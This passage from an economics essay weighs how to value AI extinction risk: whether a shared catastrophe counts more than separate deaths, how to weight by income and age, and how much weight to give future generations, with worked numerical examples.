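| 1.1 | 2.0 | +$865 billion | +$1,075 billion |

The safety programme passes if the shared risk counts about 9% more than the separate deaths, which requires an exponent of only 1.013. Slower deployment passes if the shared risk counts at least 87.5% as much as the separate deaths, but at a uniform VSL of $10 million, the shared risk would have to count 20% more.

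The factor also depends on the analyst's starting point. With an exponent of 1.1, the shared risk is twice as bad if the analyst starts from the value of preventing 100,000 deaths, but 6.3 times as bad if the analyst starts from the value of preventing one.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) defends catastrophe aversion by comparing it to insurance. People pay more than their expected loss to avoid a large one, and Kent applies the same reasoning to lives. Some physicists had offered reassurance that the Long Island particle collider had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit means 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that such a gamble is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, which no government would have approved.

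The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks. Losing a second $10,000 hurts more than losing the first because the person is already poorer, but the last victim of a catastrophe doesn't lose more by dying than the first did. If the shared catastrophe is worse, the reason must be something other than each victim's own loss.

Two cases that Rheinberger and Treich discuss show that a shared catastrophe can be either better or worse than separate deaths. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft is defective. Each person faces the same risk whether they fly together or separately, but if they fly together, nobody in the family is likely to be left grieving. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately so that one of them survives to govern.

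### The evolutionary argument

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect people to fear shared risks more than separate ones. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out which attitude to risk natural selection would favour. When conditions vary for everyone at once, selection favours individuals who are more averse to risks that strike everyone together than to risks that strike each person separately.

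Because population growth compounds, shared catastrophes typically shrink a lineage more than separate deaths with the same average loss. Suppose one lineage loses 1% of its members to separate deaths every generation. Another has a 2% chance each generation of losing half its members and otherwise loses nobody, so its average loss is also 1%. Over 100 generations, the second lineage will typically suffer two disasters and end up at 25% of its original size, while the first will still have 37%.

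Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the general rule, which is to average the logarithm of growth over the conditions that everyone shares. Here that average is

0.98 × ln(1) + 0.02 × ln(0.5) = −0.0139,

which corresponds to a long-run growth factor of about 0.986. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, describes a more extreme case, in which everyone has an even chance of having no children or two. If the chances are separate, a large population stays about the same size. If everyone shares the same luck, the average over all possible futures is also constant, but only because of a small chance of an enormous population. After ten generations there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the population is 1,024 times as large, and otherwise it is extinct.

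Differences in behavior among its members can protect a lineage from dying out. Robson describes an example from Bergstrom in which squirrels have a 75% chance of surviving the autumn if they gather enough nuts for a short winter, but only 50% if they gather enough for a long one. If 1% of winters are long, the lineage does best when 3% of its squirrels prepare for one. Those squirrels keep the lineage alive through long winters and only slightly slow its growth. Differences in behavior don't protect a lineage against a catastrophe that kills every member.

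In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) qualify the theory by finding conditions under which shared variation in the fertility of the young speeds up population growth. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* treats shared changes in birth and death rates separately from disasters that cut the population at once. An AI catastrophe would be such a disaster, so these findings do little to weaken the theory's application to it.

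It is harder to justify a policy by appealing to evolution, because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and that could include cruelty to rivals. Robson's rule is also too extreme for a government to follow literally. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule would require a country to give up almost everything to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction.

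The theory could still help explain what people want, which matters because willingness to pay is based on people's preferences, whatever their origin. But if it did explain them, people would fear shared risks more than separate ones, and in most surveys they don't. The arithmetic of growth is more persuasive to someone who already wants the group to survive, and that person doesn't need evolution as a reason.

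### Risks people accept for themselves and for everyone

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) base a similar conclusion on people's concern for their descendants. Someone who cares about their family line has a reason to fear extinction more than their own death, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

In their model, *m* is the yearly chance of an ordinary death and *M* is the yearly chance of extinction. A selfish person gives next year's welfare a weight of (1 − *m*) × (1 − *M*), while a family line of constant size gives it a weight of 1 − *M*. If *m* is 2% and *M* is 0.1%, the selfish person discounts next year's welfare by about 2.1% and the family line discounts it by 0.1%.

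In their paper on p(doom), Growiec and Prettner infer that people may accept a risk of death for themselves that humanity should refuse. A climber, for example, might accept a 1% risk of dying on a mountain. If all 100 million people in the example country took that risk separately, about 99 million would survive. If they all hung from one rope, each person's risk would still be 1%, but there would be a 1% chance that all 100 million died.

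Growiec and Prettner also doubt that the public's attitude to risk will decide the matter. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice. These people's careers suggest unusually little fear of such risks, and they may feel that rivals leave them no choice. If the highest extinction risks that five developers would accept were 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%, three of them would wait until the risk fell to 1% or less, but the boldest would launch at 10% and expose everyone.

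The evidence about these leaders is an unmeasured impression from public appearances, and people who gamble with their own careers may be more careful with other people's lives. But one bold developer is enough to cause the problem.

Their way of accounting for extra fear of extinction is less convincing. They say it would simply add to the discount rate, but a higher rate also lowers the value placed on the future that extinction would destroy. In their results for AI that raises growth to 30%, increasing the rate from 1% to 5% lowers the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 69% to 34% when gamma is 1, but raises it from 0.22% to 0.28% when gamma is 1.5. An analyst who wants to represent catastrophe aversion needs a separate weight for it.

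*The Paradox of Doom* adds that people who come to believe in a high extinction risk may become less willing to pay to reduce it, because they expect a shorter future. If the annual risk is 0.2%, humanity can expect to last 500 years, and cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points adds 26 years. If the annual risk is 2%, humanity can expect to last 50 years, and the same cut adds only three months.

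This depends on the danger continuing indefinitely. If the danger from AI lasts one decade, a fall from 20% to 19.9% adds as much to the chance of surviving it as a fall from 2.0% to 1.9%. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for cases where people believe a measure would lower the risk for years to come.

### Equal risks, known victims and final outcomes

Concern for fairness can lead to the opposite conclusion, that a shared catastrophe is better than separate deaths. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that people who prefer equal risks must also prefer shared catastrophes, if they judge a danger only by how many people might die. To see why, suppose two people face separate risks of death that add up to 20%.

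| Risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 5% and 15% | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% |

Equal risks make it more likely that both die. If one death has a harm of 1 and two deaths a harm of *H*, equal risks are better only when

0.18 + 0.01*H* < 0.185 + 0.0075*H*,

which means that *H* is less than 2. Anyone who prefers equal risks on these terms must think that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one.

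Rheinberger and Treich report an experiment with the same percentages, in which Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to share out a scarce serum on an island of 100. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk, or give it all to the northerners, who would then face a 5% risk while the southerners faced 15%. All but one chose equal doses.

Those answers don't prove that people like catastrophes, because they may care about fair chances as well as the number of deaths. Someone who cares about both can want equal doses and still fear a shared disaster. In the example country, the disease and the AI catastrophe both give everyone a 1 in 1,000 risk, so fairness about risks gives no reason to prefer either.

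The philosopher John Broome made a broader objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a government knows that a project will kill one particular man. No amount of money would compensate him, so the project fails a cost-benefit test. If the government knows only that the project will kill one unidentified person among a million, everyone might accept a small payment for the risk, and the project passes. One death is certain in both cases, so the value placed on it is finite only because nobody knows who will die.

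One possible defence of leaving the disease alone is that most people come out ahead, because about 99.9 million survivors still have the $10,500 a head that the country saved. If the country leaves the AI risk alone, people die only if the catastrophe happens, and then nobody survives to benefit from the savings. Everyone also knows in advance that they would be among the victims.

Broome's objection is strong against the claim that people are compensated for a risk of extinction, but it doesn't provide a better number. Nobody knows whether the catastrophe will happen, and people accept that kind of uncertainty whenever they drive. A rule against putting any finite price on death would also stop governments from building roads, because some people will die on them.

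The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a different approach in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), which judges the outcomes people might end up with rather than the prospects they face beforehand. For each possible outcome, the analyst finds the level of welfare that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, and then averages those levels.

Let welfare be 100 for the living and 0 for the dead, and let the equal level be the square of the average square root of welfare. The disease lowers the equal level from 100 to (0.999 × 10)² = 99.8, while the AI catastrophe lowers its expected value to 0.999 × 100 = 99.9. The disease therefore does about twice as much harm, because it leaves some people dead while others live, whereas everyone shares the same fate under the catastrophe.

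This conclusion is hard to accept for extinction. It implies that a country should prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of its own end to 100,000 deaths, even though the only advantage is that no survivors would be better off than the victims. Other theories support the opposite conclusion. For example, Al-Najjar and Pomatto's (2015) model of how people respond to shared risks supports precautionary penalties for policies that expose many people to the same risk.

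### What people choose

Most surveys have found catastrophe acceptance. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on risks to life, of which 13 show acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. 23% would have spent a safety budget on preventing the large accidents. Rheinberger's study of road accidents gave the exponent of 0.84 in the table above. With that exponent, the AI catastrophe is only a third as bad as the disease.

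People's choices can change with how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Druckman later gave people both descriptions together, and 43% chose the certain option.

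Small changes in the sample or setting also affect the results. In one study, 100 of 118 people approved of sacrificing one person for certain instead of exposing 100 people to a 1% risk each. When Keller and Sarin repeated it, 42 of 53 preferred the risk. A study of 22 senior French officials and another on nuclear accidents both found strong catastrophe aversion. AI seems closer to nuclear power than to road traffic because it is unfamiliar and ordinary people have little control over it.

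These surveys are poor evidence about extinction. Most involve fewer than 1,000 lives, in events such as train crashes that society survives. Part of the acceptance may also come from psychological numbing, the inability to feel much more about 1,000 deaths than about 100. If so, an analyst has little reason to build that acceptance into a policy, because the respondents might well reject it on reflection.

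In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judge human extinction. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

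Only 23% in the main experiment chose the second difference, which the researchers call finding extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to a little under half when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It was about half when the question emphasised the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. The researchers conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and think little about the future that extinction would prevent.

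Someone can choose the first difference and still think extinction is much worse than its death toll, because the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second. If the 80% catastrophe has a harm of 80, such a person could give extinction any harm up to 160, while a count of deaths gives 100. So the 23% shouldn't be read as evidence against giving extinction extra weight. The safety programme needs an extra weight of only 9% to pass, which is compatible even with the majority's answer.

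In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, a later set of studies, Coleman, Caviola and two colleagues examined how highly people in the United States and China prioritize preventing extinction. Participants wanted society to spend much more on it. The median American participant put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority. These studies addressed a different question, so they don't retest the 2019 result, but they too suggest that people treat extinction as one serious problem among several.

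### Counting the extra harm once

The extra harm of extinction can include the loss of everyone who would have lived later. An analyst who raises the value of the safety programme because extinction is uniquely bad, and then adds a separate value for future people, may count that loss twice. Growiec and Prettner's reason for fearing extinction more, that births can't make up for it, is itself a concern for descendants. Kent avoids the problem by first counting only the deaths of people now alive, then adding future lives separately.

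A survey can separate the two by asking people to compare the disease with the AI catastrophe twice. The first question describes the catastrophe as it would be. The second adds that people from elsewhere would resettle the country, so that just as many people would later live there, and just as well. Any extra weight people still give the catastrophe in the second answer comes from the deaths happening together or from the loss of things like the country's language and traditions.

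Suppose people say the catastrophe is 1.5 times as bad as the disease in the first version and 1.1 times as bad in the second. The programme's protection is then worth 1.5 × $960 billion = $1,440 billion, of which 0.4 × $960 billion = $384 billion reflects concern for future people. An analyst who adds another $384 billion for future people to the $1,440 billion counts that concern twice. Anyone valuing future people separately should start from 1.1 × $960 billion = $1,056 billion, which already exceeds the programme's cost by $6 billion.

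The same check applies to concern for others. When people say in a survey what they would pay to protect everyone from an AI catastrophe, their answers may already include their fear of a shared disaster, so the analyst shouldn't also multiply those answers by 1.1.

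## Weighting gains and losses by income and disadvantage

Rich and poor people face the same danger from a catastrophe that would kill everyone, but adding up what they would pay to avoid it gives more weight to the rich. Suppose half the people in the example country earn $120,000 a year and have a VSL of $15 million, while the other half earn $40,000 and have a VSL of $5 million. The safety programme is worth $15,000 to each richer person and $5,000 to each poorer one. The average is $10,000, so the total is still $1.0 trillion, but three-quarters of it comes from the richer half.

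This matters most when a measure protects some people more than others. Suppose one measure cut the richer half's risk by 1 in 1,000 and another cut the poorer half's by 2 in 1,000. The first would save 50,000 expected lives and the second 100,000, yet the first would be worth $750 billion and the second only $500 billion. The second is valued less because poorer people have less money to spare, not because they care less about staying alive.

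There are three usual responses. The first is to use one average VSL for everybody. The second is to keep people's own valuations but give more weight to a poor person's dollar, in costs as well as benefits. The third is to replace dollar values with a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes based on each person's welfare.

### One average VSL

US agencies already use one average VSL for everybody. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, attributes this partly to a moral dislike of valuing people by income, and notes that surveys find no public support for giving the rich priority in saving lives. Officials showed the same dislike over an airline safety rule described in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013). They refused to use a higher VSL for passengers, who are richer than average, even though passengers would have borne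 the costs as well as received the benefits. However, agencies often raise the VSL to allow for future income growth, so they adjust for income differences between years but not between people.

The main objection to using an average VSL is that it can force poor people to buy more safety than they want. Suppose the safety programme cost only $9,500 a head and the government charged everyone the same. At a uniform VSL of $10 million, its benefits would exceed its costs by $50 billion. But each poorer person would pay $9,500 for protection worth $5,000 to them, and might much rather spend the difference on rent or a doctor.

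Cass Sunstein replies that the answer depends on who pays. If the people protected bear the full cost, using a VSL above their own makes them worse off by their own standards. If someone else pays, they can gain even from safety they would not have bought themselves. In this example, if the richer half paid the whole bill, at $19,000 each, every poorer person would gain $5,000 and every richer person would lose $4,000.

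### Weighting dollars by income

Using an average VSL adjusts only the benefits for income, while income weights adjust both benefits and costs. A common choice is to make the weight inversely proportional to income, which is right if each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If a dollar has a weight of 1 for someone earning $80,000, its weight is two-thirds for someone earning $120,000 and 2 for someone earning $40,000.

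The table applies these weights to the safety programme at its actual cost of $10,500 per person. Under the second way of paying for it, everyone pays 13.125% of a year's income, which is $15,750 for the richer half and $5,250 for the poorer half. This raises the same total.

| Weighted amount per person | Richer half | Poorer half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
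| Flat charge of $10,500 | $7,000 | $21,000 | $14,000 |
| Charge proportional to income | $10,500 | $10,500 | $10,500 |

The programme's unweighted loss is $50 billion. Weighting raises the loss eightfold, to $400 billion, with the flat charge but leaves it unchanged with the proportional charge. The protection is identical in both cases, so an analyst needs to know how the government will pay for it to judge whether it is worthwhile for a country with unequal incomes.

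The programme would fail with the proportional charge whatever the weights, because both groups would pay more than the protection is worth to them. It could pass if the richer half paid everything. Each richer person would then pay $21,000, a net loss of $6,000, or $4,000 after weighting. Each poorer person would gain a weighted $10,000, making the total weighted gain $300 billion. But the government could produce a weighted gain of $400 billion by taking $6,000 from each richer person and giving it to a poorer one in cash. This is the standard argument for leaving redistribution to taxes and benefits. It is a good reason to prefer cash if the government would actually make the transfer, but a much weaker one otherwise.

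The result also depends on how fast the VSL rises with income. The example assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income. If the elasticity were 0.55, as in the wage studies, and the average VSL stayed the same, the programme would be worth about $12,930 to each richer person and $7,070 to each poorer one. The weighted average benefit would be about $11,380. The programme would then pass by $88 billion with the proportional charge and fail by $262 billion with the flat one. With the proportional charge, it passes at any elasticity below about 0.83.

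Applying income weights to an average VSL is a mistake, because the average has already raised the value of the poorer half's safety and the weights raise it again. If everyone's protection is worth $10,000 before weighting, the weights change this to $20,000 for the poorer half and $6,667 for the richer half, for an average of $13,333. In the original example, the programme would then pass by $283 billion with the proportional charge, even though both groups would rather keep their money.

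Governments disagree about whether to use such weights. Adler cites the UK Treasury's 2022 guidance as an example of official use. In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 endorsed the weights, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025, which put the 2003 circular back in force. A federal agency valuing an AI safety measure today would therefore probably use an average VSL and unweighted costs. As far as Adler knows, no government has yet applied a social welfare function directly.

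### Measuring welfare instead of dollars

A utilitarian social welfare function adds up everyone's welfare. A prioritarian one first applies a function *g* to each person's welfare. Because *g* rises more and more slowly, gains to the worse off count for more. When the future is uncertain, the ex ante version applies *g* to each person's expected welfare, while the ex post version applies *g* to their welfare in each possible outcome and then takes the average.

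Adler and colleagues compare how these approaches value a small cut in one person's risk of dying in a single period. As in the earlier VSL formula, *p* is the chance of surviving, *u* and *v* are welfare if the person lives or dies, and *u*′ and *v*′ are the welfare gained from one more dollar in each case. Expected welfare is *U* = *p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *v*.

| Method | Value of a small cut in risk |
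|---|---|
| VSL | (*u* − *v*) / [*p* × *u*′ + (1 − *p*) × *v*′] |
| Utilitarian | *u* − *v* |
| Ex ante prioritarian | *g*′(*U*) × (*u* − *v*) |
| Ex post prioritarian | *g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*) |

The VSL is the utilitarian value divided by the usefulness of an extra dollar. This division gives more weight to people who need money less, so a cost-benefit analysis without explicit weights amounts to a utilitarian calculation weighted in favour of the rich.

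If welfare is the natural logarithm of income in thousands of dollars, and zero at death, it is 4.79 for the richer person in the example and 3.69 for the poorer one. If both have the same chance of survival, the richer person's safety is worth 3.9 times as much as the poorer person's under the VSL formula and 1.3 times as much under the utilitarian formula. The ex ante prioritarian values are equal if *g* is also a logarithm. If *g* is −1/*x*, which gives stronger priority to the worse off, the richer person's safety is worth only 0.77 times as much. The choice of *g* determines whether the poorer person's stronger claim outweighs the richer person's greater loss.

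None of the four formulas depends on whether people die separately or all at once, so an analyst has to add any extra weight for a shared catastrophe.

*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison to whole lifetimes. The utilitarian value of saving someone is their expected lifetime welfare if they survive the year minus their lifetime welfare if they die during it. The ex ante prioritarian value multiplies this difference by *g*′ evaluated at their expected lifetime welfare. The ex post value applies *g* to the welfare of each possible lifetime before taking the difference.

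Adler and colleagues illustrate the effect of age with a case from the philosopher Greg Bognar, in which one dose of a drug would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two. If every year is equally good and *g* is a logarithm, the ex post value is ln(30/20) = 0.41 for the younger patient and ln(80/70) = 0.13 for the older one, so the younger patient's ten years count about three times as much. They prove that both kinds of prioritarian always favour the young more than a utilitarian does, if the people compared have the same lifetime pattern of income and survival chances. The VSL lacks this property. Prioritarians also take past income into account, so someone who grew up poor has a stronger claim than someone with the same income now who grew up rich.

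Adler calculates the values for five income groups, using incomes and death rates based on US data. The table uses his results, with a logarithmic *g* for moderate priority and −1/*x* for strong priority.

| Method | Aged 20 relative to aged 60, both in the poorest fifth | Richest fifth relative to poorest fifth, both aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| VSL | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| Utilitarian | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Ex post prioritarian, moderate | 5.3 | 1.2 |
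| Ex post prioritarian, strong | 12.2 | 0.7 |

Most people seem to want to favour the young but not the rich, and moderate priority comes closest to doing that. In the lifetime study, Adler and colleagues reached the same conclusion with slightly different income groups. The VSL at the 90th percentile of income was generally more than 20 times that at the 10th, while the ratio for the social welfare functions stayed between 0.5 and 3.

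These VSL ratios are probably too large. Adler's welfare formula makes the VSL rise by more than 1% for each 1% rise in income, about twice the rate in the wage studies. In both models, people also spend each year's income in that year, which lowers the VSL of young people who in reality could borrow or get help from their parents. The social welfare functions avoid the second problem because they don't divide by the usefulness of a dollar.

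Their practical disadvantage, though, is that someone has to choose *g* and a common scale for different people's welfare, and willingness to pay doesn't determine either. Income weights are an easier substitute for small changes, but Adler points out that they can only approximate the utilitarian result. No set of weights on dollars reproduces ex post prioritarianism.

### Rich and poor countries

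Incomes differ much more between countries than within most of them. Imagine two countries of 100 million people each. The first has an average income of $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million, and the second has an average income of $6,000 and a VSL of $1 million. A measure that cuts extinction risk by 1 in 1,000 saves 100,000 expected lives in each country. At these VSLs, the measure is worth $1 trillion to the first country and $100 billion to the second.

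The gap helps in deciding how to share the cost. If the measure costs $550 billion and the countries split it equally, the poorer one pays $275 billion, almost half its yearly income, for protection worth $100 billion to it. If they pay in proportion to what the protection is worth to them, the richer country pays $500 billion and the poorer one $50 billion. Each then pays about 8% of a year's income for protection worth twice that amount to it.

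The burden is even only if the VSL rises in proportion to income. With an elasticity of 0.55, the poorer country's VSL would be $2.8 million, and under the same rule it would pay about $120 billion, or 20% of its income, against 7% for the richer country. Paying according to benefit can therefore be hard on the poor, and a negotiator who cares about fairness might prefer to set payments as shares of income.

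The gap does more harm when one country imposes a risk on another. Suppose companies in the richer country could earn $1.2 trillion from an AI launch that raises everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. The unweighted loss is $1.1 trillion, so the launch passes a cost-benefit test, although the poorer country bears half the expected deaths and gets none of the profit. If a poorer citizen's dollar counts ten times as much as a richer citizen's, the loss is $2.0 trillion and the launch fails. Using the richer country's VSL for everyone gives the same result. Climate economists have faced a similar problem, and Adler and colleagues mention the pressure on these economists to use one VSL for all countries.

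If the richer country paid the poorer one more than $100 billion in compensation, both could be better off by their own valuations. Without that payment, the low dollar value placed on a poor person's safety makes it cheaper to endanger them.

### Whether priority for the worse off favours faster AI

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism makes the best launch date earlier, because it gives extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor, who on his account should prefer an earlier launch. He accepts one small effect in the other direction, since this weighting also gives more weight to old people's wishes for their grandchildren.

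The argument about the poor relies partly on his claim that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich ones, despite being younger. He cites two demographic papers for this but gives no figures for any country. The claim can't be true of every possible pair of countries, as an invented pair shows.

| Age | Rich country: share of people | Rich country: years left | Poor country: share of people | Poor country: years left |
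|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 74 | 50% | 56 |
| 40 | 50% | 44 | 40% | 31 |
| 70 | 35% | 17 | 10% | 10 |
| Average | | 39 | | 41 |

People in the poor country have fewer years left at every age, yet their average years left is higher because so many of them are children. Whether this happens between real countries depends on how old the rich country's population is and how early people die in the poor one. Bostrom's argument would be safer if he compared people of the same age, since a poor 40-year-old has less time to wait than a rich one. Poverty itself also separately supports his argument, provided the benefits of AI reach the poor.

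The larger problem is deciding who is worse off. In the example country, the two younger groups gain 2.9 times as many life-years from slower deployment as the oldest group loses. If each life-year is weighted in inverse proportion to the years a person has left, the calculation becomes a count of lives and slower deployment comes out worse, which supports Bostrom. But under the ex post formula with a logarithmic *g*, the younger groups' gains rise to 4.7 times the oldest group's loss, so priority for the worse off strengthens the case for delay.

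These results are consistent because they assume different things about survival. Bostrom forecasts longer lives for the young in rich countries, which would make the old worse off over a whole lifetime, while the proof that prioritarians favour the young gives both generations the same survival chances at each age. Under the ex post approach, however, how badly someone's life could turn out also matters, and a 25-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had far less life than a 75-year-old who dies in the same launch.

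This changes how much risk is acceptable. The next table returns to the now-or-never choice, with 20 extra years of life if the launch succeeds. It compares the highest extinction risk at which the launch raises life expectancy with the highest risk acceptable under the ex post formula, again with a logarithmic *g* and equally good years. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from Bostrom or Adler.

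| Age now | Raises life expectancy | Ex post prioritarian |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27% | 16% |
| 50 | 40% | 32% |
| 75 | 62.5% | 58% |
| Whole country | 35% | 24% |

If success brings 1,400 more years of life, the figure for the whole country falls from 97% to 81%. In both cases, concern for the people who would be worst off if the launch failed is a reason to demand a safer launch.

At an extinction risk of 25%, the ex post formula rejects the launch even though launching raises life expectancy in all three age groups. Adler and colleagues note that ex post prioritarianism can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. The ex ante version can't, but it violates another plausible principle, that we should prefer the policy with the better distribution of final outcomes. Someone who favors the ex ante version will find Bostrom's conclusion easier to accept, but they still have to show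 that the old and the poor are worse off over their whole lives.

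## Deciding what weight people not yet born should have

Weights for income and disadvantage apply to living people, but an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from being born. An analyst can treat that loss in three ways: count only what living people would pay for the sake of their descendants, add a weight for future people whatever the living want, or leave future people out. A person-affecting view suggests the last option, because people who never exist can't be worse off for it.

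Suppose each citizen of the example country would pay $10,000 for the safety programme's protection and another $200 to make later generations more likely to exist.

| How future people enter | Value of the programme per citizen | After the $10,500 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Through what the living would pay | $10,200 | −$300 |
| Through a planner's weight worth $20,000 per citizen | $30,000 | +$19,500 |
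| Not at all | $10,000 | −$500 |

If the weight given to future people is based on what the living would pay to help them, it depends on the preferences of the living. If citizens would pay $500 for later generations, the programme would break even, and if they would pay nothing, future people would get no weight. A planner who sets the weight independently overrides those preferences. Everyone has to pay $10,500 for a programme for which they would pay at most $10,200, so every living citizen ends up $300 worse off by their own standards. That is acceptable only if future people have a claim that doesn't depend on how much the living care about them.

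Supporters of person-affecting views deny that merely possible people have such a claim, because a loss has to be a loss for somebody. The best-known difficulty is that most large policies change who is born, by changing who meets whom and when they have children. A government that poisoned the soil for 200 years could say that its victims have no complaint, since different people would have been born under a cleaner policy. Most people think the government would still have done something wrong. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2022 survey in which respondents tended to judge that creating happy people is good, though that doesn't show what they would pay for it.

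Even a person-affecting view counts children who will be born before a catastrophe strikes, because they would exist anyway and would die in it. If they account for a fifth of the life-years at stake, as in Shulman and Thornley's estimate, counting them would raise the safety programme's value from $1.0 trillion to $1.25 trillion, which is enough for it to pass. Bostrom's models leave these children out, so the models count fewer people than the view he adopts.

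### Jones's term for future generations

Jones adds future people to his spending model with one extra term. In his selfish baseline, the value of surviving is *V*, the value of the rest of a typical American's life. With concern for the future, it becomes

*V* + *N* × *V*_F,

where *V*_F is the value of one future life and *N* is the number of future people who count, as a multiple of today's population. Jones sets *N* at 1, so the future population is the same size as the present one. He sets *V*_F at twice *V*, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a typical 40-year-old. The stake is then *V* + 2*V* = 3*V*. He considers this conservative, since people after a successful transition to AI might be much richer and live longer.

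Optimal spending less than triples, rising from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The extra spending lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. In the simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, average spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs in which spending nothing is best falls from 33.1% to 15.0%.

Putting exactly 3*V* into Jones's formula gives 27.4%, so the published 29.5% seems to come from a somewhat larger stake. The formula gives 29.5% if the living have ten fewer years left when the danger arrives, as in his baseline, but the newborns lose none, which makes the stake about 3.7 times as large.

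Counting future people makes more difference when the model includes the cost of all ten years of spending instead of one. At Jones's 1% risk, a selfish person would then spend nothing, so the whole case for spending comes from people who don't exist yet. If including the future generation triples the stake, the best level of spending is 2.7% of GDP a year. If it makes the stake 3.7 times as large, the best level is 4.9%. These figures are calculated from Jones's formula.

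Jones describes the term as modest altruism on the part of the living. It implies that someone who would pay $10,000 for their own protection would pay $20,000 more for the sake of future people. If people care that much, the term doesn't override their preferences, but nobody has shown that they do. If they don't, a government that uses the term is giving future people more weight than its citizens do.

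For the example country, counting people not yet born raises the safety programme's value from $1.0 trillion to $3.0 trillion, almost three times its cost. The programme would still be worth its cost if the country counted a future population only one-fortieth the size of the present one. Slower deployment changes from a loss of $200 billion to a gain of $1.8 trillion, because the value of lower AI risk triples while the harm from delayed medicine stays the same. That harm doesn't grow because people born after the treatments arrive lose nothing from the delay.

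### When some people survive

The tripling assumes that the catastrophe is extinction. If some people survive, they can have children, and the loss to future generations depends on how far the population recovers. The table keeps Jones's assumptions and counts one future generation.

| Catastrophe | Loss of present lives | Reduction in the next generation | Multiplier on the value of present lives |
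|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 80% die, no recovery | 80% | 80% | 3 |
| 80% die, half the gap closed | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| 80% die, full recovery | 80% | 0% | 1 |

For example, if survivors close half the gap, the loss is 0.8 for the living plus 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the future, or twice the loss of present lives alone. Survivors lower the multiplier only if they have enough children to rebuild the population.

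The difference between extinction and near-extinction is much larger for a planner who counts many generations. A population that recovers in 200 years loses some of its first few generations, whereas extinction removes all future generations. The analyst therefore needs to know what kind of catastrophe a measure prevents. A measure that mainly prevents engineered plagues with many survivors shouldn't get the full multiplier. One that prevents machines from taking permanent control without killing anyone needs a different method, because there are no deaths to multiply.

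### How much less the distant future should count

Jones's choice of one future generation is arbitrary. The usual alternative is to count every later generation but to discount the more distant ones. The discount rate has three parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + yearly chance of extinction + gamma × growth rate.

Pure time preference is a preference for having a benefit sooner just because it is sooner. The discount rate also includes the chance of extinction, because a benefit is lost if nobody is alive to enjoy it. It includes growth, multiplied by gamma, because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. With no pure time preference, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, a gamma of 2 and growth of 1.5%, the rate is 0 + 0.1% + 2 × 1.5% = 3.1%.

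Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over a century. A benefit 100 years away is worth 37% of its undiscounted value at a 1% rate and 5.2% at 3%. The table also shows what each rate implies for the safety programme, assuming that a new generation as large as today's population arrives every 30 years and that, as before, each future life is worth twice the average remaining life of people alive today.

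| Yearly rate | Value today of $10 million in 100 years | Future generations counted, in effect | Safety programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.0 million | 33 | $67 trillion |
| 1% | $3.7 million | 2.9 | $6.7 trillion |
| 3% | $520,000 | 0.7 | $2.4 trillion |
| 7% | $11,500 | 0.15 | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, Jones's single generation is equivalent to a discount rate of about 2.3%. The programme is worthwhile at any rate below about 13%, but the rate still determines how much more the country should spend on other measures.

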